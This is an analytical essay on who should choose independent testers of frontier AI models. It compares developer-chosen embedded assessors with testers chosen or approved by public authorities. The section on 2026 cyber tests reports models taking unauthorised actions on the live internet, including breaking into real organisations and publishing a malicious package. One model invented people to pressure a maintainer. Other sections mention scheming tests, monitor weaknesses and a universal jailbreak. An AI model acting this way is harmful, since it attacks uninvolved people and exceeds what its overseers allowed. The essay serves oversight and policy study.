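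Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight in their decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. This would make it harder for the developer to answer a critical report by saying that the evaluators had looked at the wrong thing, though the developer would still write the claims.

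### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's first partner after the essay was Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as Anthropic intends.

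A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, so each company's share would be far larger than anything METR has raised. The money is for building capacity, and some of Anthropic's share may not go to Accenture as a fee.

Anthropic chose Accenture, which was already one of its large customers. Accenture therefore has a reason to care whether Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is safe, but a damaging report could also embarrass it in front of clients to whom it has recommended Claude. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole is large enough to do without Anthropic's money, but Faculty may come to depend on it.

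Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said that pooled or government money would be better. It also noted that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and that many details were still undecided. No public authority helped choose Accenture, and the two companies can end the arrangement without one's approval.

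### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more specific about publication. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

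Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged communications with lawyers, and details of how it builds its models. METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

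This arrangement is much better than a contract that requires written approval for everything. If Anthropic cut a paragraph because it was embarrassing, METR could say publicly that the cut was unjustified, and Anthropic would have to explain itself.

But these terms don't seem to govern everything METR writes about Anthropic. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

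Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable worry, since a method that makes AI research much faster would be valuable to a competitor, and dangerous if the competitor were careless. But the redactions also prevent readers from checking the conclusion. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different view.

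Some critics object to the choice of METR itself. A month before the details came out, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, and that the company could take away any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

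Anthropic can end the arrangement, but the October terms make that more awkward because METR could tell the public that it had lost its access. The complaint about friendships is harder to address with a contract. People who understand the most advanced models well enough to evaluate them often know the people who build them, and an evaluation organisation that excluded everyone with such ties might struggle to find staff.

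Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that a good evaluation requires expert evaluators and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face may carry out such evaluations itself, since Anthropic was holding early talks with it and several other organisations.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. It chose Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Mowshowitz thought all four were good picks. Their tasks overlap less than one might expect.

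| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, including versions saved during training, plus training data, monitoring records and talks with researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Access to the inner workings of models, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |
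| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

OpenAI sets the scope of each assessment, and the assessor has some freedom within it. For example, OpenAI specified which training run METR would examine, but METR decides what to look for. The two have also agreed in principle that METR will test OpenAI's monitoring system again, after a three-week exercise earlier in the autumn found several new weaknesses in it.

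Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot with OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

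Critics have focused on the agreements' rules about talking to staff. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

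Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for two days during a training run. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It may also discourage employees from raising a problem that only a few people know about, because OpenAI could easily guess who had mentioned it.

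Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR uses its own funding, as it always does. OpenAI generally offers to pay assessors, so Apollo and Goodfire could accept a fee, but it is unclear whether they do.

Goodfire's position is the most unusual because its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The same article cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire presumably cares about its independence, then, but helping a developer debug its training runs is a different job from telling the public whether those runs are safe.

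Apollo plans two reports, one on whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and one on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI may ask for similar redactions. Both organisations can tell readers how the redactions affect their conclusions.

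Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it has access to at least one of them. This is a serious gap, because examining models the public never sees is one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI describes as independent, but the public won't learn of any problems found in internal models, even serious ones.

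The timing of publication is negotiable too. Constantin reported that the principles OpenAI issued in September include time to fix problems before the findings are published, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on responsible disclosure periods. Such delays make sense for a new jailbreak but are harder to justify for a finding that, for example, staff seldom read a monitoring system's alerts.

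The 2025 contract excerpts made the terms of the agreement confidential. Transluce, like Apollo, has negotiated the right to describe the conditions it works under, and will document them using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This change could be important because most of what critics know about the limits of these pilots comes from the assessors' own announcements.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December, which is much shorter than Apollo's, and the published terms don't specify whether either side can end it early. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but no outside body can overrule the company. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating its second engagement.

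Transluce acknowledges that it doesn't have the access Altman promised, and describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, responded to critics by saying that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an outsider who reads the raw reasoning of an unreleased model sees far more than earlier testers usually did but far less than an employee who can join any meeting.

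### The same few organisations

A small number of organisations do much of this work. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model before release, the company named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs (a security firm now called Irregular) and the American and British government institutes. Two of these organisations were on OpenAI's list of embedded assessors a year later.

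METR has worked with almost every large American developer. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic in September, and has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's list of updates shows seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, safeguards and risk reports between October 2025 and early November 2026, and three of OpenAI's. Apollo Research also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for the model's system card, looking for deception, scheming and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research* page.

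OpenAI's announcements of November 2025 and November 2026 name six private organisations: METR, Apollo, Irregular, Goodfire, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. Anthropic's October update names three that were already working with it: METR, SecureBio and Accenture. That makes seven organisations, and METR and SecureBio work with both companies. This count is a minimum because it leaves out government institutes and any organisation that appears only in a system card.

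Because METR works with five companies, it can compare what it sees at one with what it sees at another. A developer that treats METR badly also risks a public complaint from an organisation its competitors use. But if METR's methods miss a kind of misbehaviour, they may miss it at all five companies.

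## The case for letting the developer choose

The fullest account of the developers' reasoning comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models. In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Forum assumes that developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. Together with statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, the report supports an argument with five premises:

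- The developer knows best where a new model has changed.
- Few outsiders are competent to test it.
- Unreleased models and dangerous findings must not leak.
- Testing has to fit the release schedule.
- The developer remains responsible for safety, so it should pick people it can learn from.

All five are reasonable, but most of them support something weaker than a free choice of testers.

### What the outsiders are for

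The Forum gives three purposes for outside assessment. One is **confirmation**, in which outsiders check the developer's own work. They might rerun a test with the same prompts and scoring, ask whether it measures what it should, or review the whole argument from the results to the release decision. For example, if a developer reports that its model falls just below a dangerous threshold, an outsider could repeat the tests behind that result.

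In **robustness** assessments, outsiders test the model with their own methods. These assessments include most red teaming, which the Forum calls adversarial testing, and work like Apollo's tests for scheming. **Supplementation** means adding skills or staff that the company lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design an internal test.

A company can choose its own outside testers when they are there to supplement its work. If it wants a virologist to improve its tests, it should pick the virologist. Having someone else choose matters most when the testers are there to confirm the company's results, at least when the aim is to convince the public. A company that only wants to find its own mistakes can hire the harshest reviewer it knows, but readers of the review can't tell whether it did.

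Robustness falls in between. It requires a tester whose methods differ from the developer's, and a developer can deliberately look for one. The Forum accepts a company's own staff for some of this work if they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. But a developer is unlikely to invite someone whose approach it has never heard of or considers a waste of time.

### Knowing where to look

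According to the Forum, internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". Suppose early tests show that a new model is much better than the previous one at planning virology experiments but hardly better at hacking. The developer can call virologists that week, while an outside body would first have to find out about the change.

Testers also need to know how to run the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots that answer a user's question. A model that works as an agent depends on the software around it, and a tester who sets that software up badly may underestimate what the model can do.

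However, developers can pass this knowledge on, and already do. OpenAI showed outside assessors of GPT-5 some of its own results so they could see where the model had improved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it provided a guide to setting up its Codex coding software, according to METR (2026). Such a guide would be just as useful to a tester OpenAI had not picked. Telling an outside body about a model months before release would take staff time and create another opportunity for leaks, but the developer has to brief its testers anyway.

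The developer's knowledge also has gaps. Constantin reported that Ahmad, who wrote the principles for assessors that OpenAI issued in September 2026, wants assessors to "identify risks we may have missed". Knowing its model well doesn't help a company choose an expert on a danger that nobody there has thought of.

### A shortage of testers

The Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. It is especially hard to find people who know both how to get the most out of a model and how, say, a biological attack would work. Methods also vary in quality, so the Forum recommends choosing assessors carefully. A bad test can be worse than none, because a model will look safer than it is if the tester can't get it to work properly.

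The shortage of qualified testers is real, but it isn't obviously a reason to let the developer choose. If only six organisations can test for a particular risk, a public authority would have to pick from the same six. A better version of the argument is that the developer has worked with several of them and knows which ones are good. However, it also knows which ones gave it the least trouble, and could choose them for that reason.

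Developers also influence how many competent testers there are. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least twelve evaluations that METR carried out with companies and three without any company involvement. All three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. A new group can't practise on unreleased versions of a closed model until the developer invites it, and a developer that prefers experienced testers may never do so. The Forum wants training programmes and an accreditation system to produce more qualified assessors. If these succeed, this premise will weaken.

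### The cyber tests of 2026

Some testers get models without safeguards, and some learn how to defeat the safeguards of models that millions of people will use. The Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any, and to get only the information they need. In the summer of 2026, several disclosures drew attention to another danger, that a model might attack strangers during testing.

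Irregular, a security firm, tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In some of its exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In four of them, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the last, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

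The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also exploited a real website during Irregular's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model compromised an outside organisation too. Irregular estimates in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot.

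The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test on seven models. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to test the models at their most capable. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, so the activity went on for up to three days before general security monitoring detected it. The institute then contained the incident within about an hour.

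Irregular's test network did not stay sealed, even though three large developers had trusted the firm. Being a government body did not protect the UK institute either. Keeping all testing in-house would not have been enough, since the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test environment. These cases are too few to show whether developers or governments pick safer testers.

They do suggest that vetting should cover the test setup as well as the tester's reputation. Someone needs to check that the network is isolated, watch the runs as they happen and be able to stop them. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with its testers, and Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. An outside party that appoints testers could require the same things.

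A defender of developer choice could reply that developers will check testers most carefully, because a careless tester puts the developer in the headlines. That may be true from now on, but the organisations that the models attacked had no say in how careful anyone was. A common standard would probably protect them better than each company's own judgment.

### Time before release

A developer about to release a model wants testers who can start immediately. It may already have a contract with testers it has worked with before and know how they handle secrets. Using an unfamiliar tester could delay the release while lawyers negotiate.

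Some testers have had very little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported in April 2025 that METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in less time than it would have liked. METR expected that more effort would have got better performance out of the models. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety, and told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors of o3 had received early versions as well as the final candidates. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and the testing before a release involves thousands of simulations. It doesn't blame its incidents on haste, but two or three days leave little time to check a complicated test environment.

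Outsiders now get more time for some kinds of work, such as Apollo's four months at OpenAI. Anthropic said METR's investigation of the incidents in Irregular's tests would initially last eight weeks, with the option of an extension. OpenAI has also said it will bring in assessors earlier in a model's development. But these longer projects mostly examine how a company trains and monitors its models, or what went wrong in an incident. A firm that tests a single model just before launch may still have only days.

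The developer also sets the release deadline that it cites as a reason to choose the tester itself. Delaying releases by a few weeks would leave time to bring in someone new. Developers would answer that a few weeks can be very expensive when a competitor is about to release its own model, and that a slow process might tempt them to test less. An outside body could avoid most of the delay by vetting several teams in advance and keeping them under contract. The launch date hardly matters for periodic assessments like METR's Frontier Risk Report.

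### Acting on what testers find

The Frontier Model Forum stresses that outside assessments complement rather than replace a company's own safety work. The developer still has to understand and fix each problem, so it benefits from testers who know its systems and will answer questions afterwards. OpenAI says the outsiders who reviewed the gpt-oss experiment exchanged material with the company for several weeks. That exchange might have had more effect than a single report from someone unfamiliar with the company.

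Developers can also point to some good choices. Even a critic like Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, so the company evidently doesn't pick only lenient ones.

But a company can be responsible for safety and still be a poor judge of who should check its work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For instance, a company may learn a lot from a tester who helps it fix jailbreaks and find little use for one who argues that it should not have released the model, though the public might want to hear from the second tester.

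A developer could hire the people it learns most from and also admit a team that someone else chose. The main difficulty is that testers are scarce, so the second team might have to come from the same few organisations as the first.

### Rejecting a tester and picking one

Suppose eight teams want to test a new model for biological risks. A developer with a right to reject could turn away one team that stores sensitive files on an insecure server and another that also works for a competitor. Somebody else could then choose among the remaining six. A developer with a right to pick could take the team it liked best and reject the other seven without giving a reason.

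People often defend the developer's right to pick testers with arguments that only support a right to reject them. Security is the clearest example. All eight teams might meet the Forum's requirement that testers prove they can handle sensitive access, and the developer then can't cite security as a reason to insist on its favourite. The shortage of competent testers justifies turning away incompetent ones. The developer's knowledge of the model is a reason for it to say which skills the testers need, and the schedule is a reason to vet several teams early. Only the wish to learn from particular people supports a right to pick, and that wish matters most for supplementation, where nobody is relying on the tester to check the developer.

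An unlimited right to reject can turn into a right to pick, because a developer could reject seven teams out of eight. American courts address a similar problem in jury selection by letting lawyers dismiss any number of jurors for a reason the judge accepts, but only a few without giving a reason. A developer could likewise have to cite a security failure, a conflict of interest or a lack of competence, and let someone else decide whether the objection is valid.

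The kind of accreditation the Forum wants could settle many of these objections before the developer saw a list of candidates. Having assessors work on the developer's premises would remove others. OpenAI's embedded assessors work in a secure environment at the company, so the security of their own servers matters less.

Some objections would still be awkward to explain in public. For example, a developer might suspect, without proof, that someone on a team had leaked a secret before. It could explain this confidentially to whoever reviews the refusal. The reviewer could then publish only how many teams the developer had turned away, so the public would still be able to notice if it had refused seven out of eight.

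## The case for a public authority choosing

If a developer could reject a tester only for a good reason, someone would have to judge the reason. A public authority is an obvious candidate, and it could also choose the testers. Its officials gain nothing from a successful launch, and they are supposed to protect everyone a model could harm, including the organisations that models broke into during the tests of 2026. The law can also give an authority the right to examine a model, so that its access doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

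There are three ways to give an authority this role:

- The state tests the model with its own staff.
- The state appoints outside experts to test it.
- The developer hires the testers, but the state has to approve them.

Suppose a new model is very good at virology. Government scientists could test it themselves, or the government could pay a university laboratory to test it. The developer could also propose a biosecurity firm to an official, who could reject it.

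### Testing by government staff

A government that employs its own testers retains what they learn from one model to the next, and the companies being tested don't pay the testers' salaries. Government testers can also work with classified information. For example, a tester with a security clearance could compare a model's advice on nerve agents with classified research on what works, which few private testers could do.

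The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

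Both institutes test models by agreement with the developers, and neither has a legal right to demand access. Even so, Anthropic made an exception for the British institute when it limited its Mythos model to American organisations. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about being left out, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

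In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute. It wanted to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a shorter explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

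The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A foreign government had interrupted the institute's access and then allowed it again, without any change in British law.

Testing in the United States is voluntary too. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing how well models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News reported that the government had not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell what the companies agreed to or what happens if a test goes badly.

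Some British politicians want the AI Security Institute to have legal powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. In November Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of a statutory power to get access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to stop a dangerous model.

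The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in early December. He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This is a serious worry for a country that builds few of the leading models. But the September episode supports the committee, because it showed that an institute that tests by invitation can lose the invitation for reasons unrelated to its work.

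### The British institute and GPT-5.5

The testing of GPT-5.5 shows both what government testers can do and how they are limited without legal powers. The British institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

OpenAI nevertheless released a version to the public, relying on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from everyone except users it had vetted. The institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. The institute was not able to run the tests needed to check this.

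Transformer objected that a private company made the final decision alone. It complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked, and that OpenAI had no duty to listen to the institute. It didn't argue that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, since the fix may have worked and OpenAI also monitors users and bans accounts.

The institute's testers did well here, and choosing different testers would not have solved the problem. They needed a right to test the final version, and perhaps the power to delay the release until they had. Those powers are separate from the choice of testers, but probably only a public authority could hold the power to delay a release.

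### Experts appointed by the European Commission

A public authority that appoints outside testers can use specialists it could never hire permanently. It might need a virologist for three weeks and an expert in industrial control systems the month after. The authority, rather than the developer, picks these specialists, without having to keep them busy between models.

The European Union's AI Act allows a public authority to choose outside evaluators. Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, may evaluate a model for two reasons. It can check whether a company is following the law if the information the company has supplied is insufficient. It can also investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, especially after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientific advisers. In both cases, the Commission may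 appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

The detailed rules were still a draft in spring 2026. The Commission adopted the final version on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission several ways to find experts. The Commission can publish a call for applicants with selection criteria, keep a standing list of suitable people and pick from it without a further procedure, use public procurement, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel. The panel's 60 members need a PhD or equivalent experience and must be independent of AI providers. When recruiting them, the Commission required 80% to come from the EU or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and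 Switzerland.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission looks at:

- ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a company
- contracts with the company under evaluation, or any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission.

Experts must declare their interests and show that they can keep information secure. The Commission only has to take the items on the list into account, so none of them automatically disqualifies anyone.

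The Commission may demand that the experts get a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for everything the company's own employees can see, and more. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so the company can't learn which tests to prepare for. A company that refuses access risks a fine. Fines under the act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

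The company cannot choose the expert, but it has a right to object by sending the Commission its reasons for thinking that the person lacks the required skill or independence. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the company's evidence is clear. This is close to the limited right of rejection that would answer most of the developers' worries about bad testers.

The campaigning organisation that published the guide to the rules had earlier criticised the draft. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed out that the EU's medicines agency bars experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and its food safety agency asks about interests from the previous five. Uuk also worried that a test of independence focused on contracts would miss research grants, free computing and seats on advisory boards.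 Such a test could also miss ties like METR's free access to companies' models.

The final rules satisfied some of these requests.

| What Uuk asked for | What the final rules require |
|---|---|
| Experts must declare their interests | Experts must declare their interests |
| The Commission must dismiss an expert who loses independence | The Commission may dismiss the expert |
| No job with an AI provider for 12 months after the appointment | No such ban |
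| The Commission must publish a summary of the findings | No such duty |
| A clear right to test versions with and without safeguards | No mention of versions, but the company may not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation |

The missing duty to publish is probably the most important of these gaps, because an expert appointed by the Commission might write a damning report that the public never learns of. The power is also very new. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An evaluation could follow if a company's answers are inadequate, but the requests alone aren't evidence of how well the experts would work in practice.

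### How banks hire their own attackers

Approving testers is much less work for a government than employing or appointing them, because the company finds them, negotiates the contract and pays them. The authority can concentrate on whether the testers are competent and whether the test covers the right things. Testing at European banks already works roughly this way.

In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for realistic simulated cyberattacks on financial institutions. An EU regulation called DORA, which has applied since January 2025, made such attacks compulsory for the institutions that authorities select, normally every three years. The law calls them threat-led penetration tests, because the attackers imitate criminals or hostile states that might really target the bank. Under DORA and its detailed testing rules of 2025, a test goes like this:

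1. The authority tells a bank that it must run a test. The bank forms a small control team, which keeps the plan secret from the staff who defend its systems.
2. The bank proposes the scope by listing its critical functions, such as payments, and the systems behind them. The authority has to validate the scope.
3. The bank hires the attackers, along with a separate provider of intelligence about likely threats. The attackers need relevant expertise, insurance, and either certification or adherence to a formal code of conduct.
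4. The intelligence provider works out who might attack this particular bank and how. The control team chooses at least three scenarios, and the attackers turn them into a plan, which the authority also has to approve.
5. The attackers spend at least 12 weeks trying to break into the bank's live systems, while the defenders don't know that it is a test.
6. The attackers report what they did, and the defenders then go through the attack with them. The bank sends the authority a summary and a plan to fix the weaknesses. The authority certifies that the test met the requirements.

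The bank therefore picks the testers, and the authority approves the scope but has less control over the testers. DORA sets conditions that outside testers must meet, but it requires the authority's express approval only when a bank wants to use its own employees. A bank that does so must still bring in outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks may use only outsiders.

This division of powers could work for AI. A developer could hire a red team it already trusts, but it would have to show an official its list of risks before testing began. If the list covered bioweapons and hacking but omitted harm to teenagers with eating disorders, the official could send it back. The developer could no longer leave out an awkward subject, though it would still have the speed and familiarity it values.

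However, it is easier to tell whether a bank has failed its test, because the attackers either reached the payment system or didn't, whereas two experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer would help a terrorist. A bank also has a strong reason to want a tough test, because it loses money when criminals get in. An AI developer would suffer only a small part of the harm from an epidemic that its model helped to start, so its choice of testers may need closer supervision.

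The EU has begun work on something similar for AI. Its voluntary code of practice for AI providers treats external evaluations as one way to show compliance with the AI Act, and also mentions public calls for evaluators. The European Commission has been consulting experts on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. Common requirements would limit whom a company could hire, even if no official approved each choice.

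The American arrangement lacks this control. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. A government does not approve an auditor by asking a company to hire one or by announcing the hiring.

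### Mock attacks on American nuclear plants

A public authority can run a test and still let the industry choose the testers. This happened at American nuclear power plants in 2004.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the guards at nuclear power plants with mock attacks. The attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the guards try to stop them. In September 2003, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised these exercises. Each plant had faced one only about every eight years. Plants put more guards on duty than usual for the exercises, and some attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and carried rubber guns.

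The NRC wanted a professional team of attackers that would travel from plant to plant. In 2004 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, chose the security company Wackenhut to supply it. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants, so its attackers would often be fighting their own colleagues. A successful attack on one of those plants would embarrass their employer in front of its customers.

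Wackenhut also supplied guards for a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee that underwent a mock attack in 2003. In January 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that some of the guards had seen computer simulations of the attack before it took place.

In September 2004 the GAO told Congress that the choice of Wackenhut raised questions about the attackers' independence. The NRC responded that its own staff would plan the exercises and judge the results, and that Wackenhut would manage the attackers separately from the guards. In 2005 Congress required a mock attack at each plant at least every three years and told the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could affect the results.

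The GAO reviewed the exercises again in March 2006 and found that they had become more frequent and more realistic. It was more worried about how the NRC had decided what kind of attack a plant must be able to survive. NRC staff had removed some weapons from their proposals after hearing from the industry. The GAO warned that this gave the appearance of industry influence, and recommended that the staff who assess threats not also collect the industry's comments.

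None of these reports showed that Wackenhut's attackers had gone easy on their colleagues at the power plants. The conflict of interest was real, but its effect is unknown. The influence on the exercises' scope is better documented, and it matters because even a completely independent attacker can't reveal that a plant is vulnerable to a weapon the exercise leaves out. An authority that chose excellent AI testers but let developers edit the list of threats would have the same problem.

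### Skills, politics, priorities and capture

Governments may not have enough people who understand advanced AI. According to Soares, the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for strong enforcement, recommends concentrating staff on the few companies with the most capable models. Skilled testers can also run a test badly, as the UK institute's mishaps with its cyber tests show.

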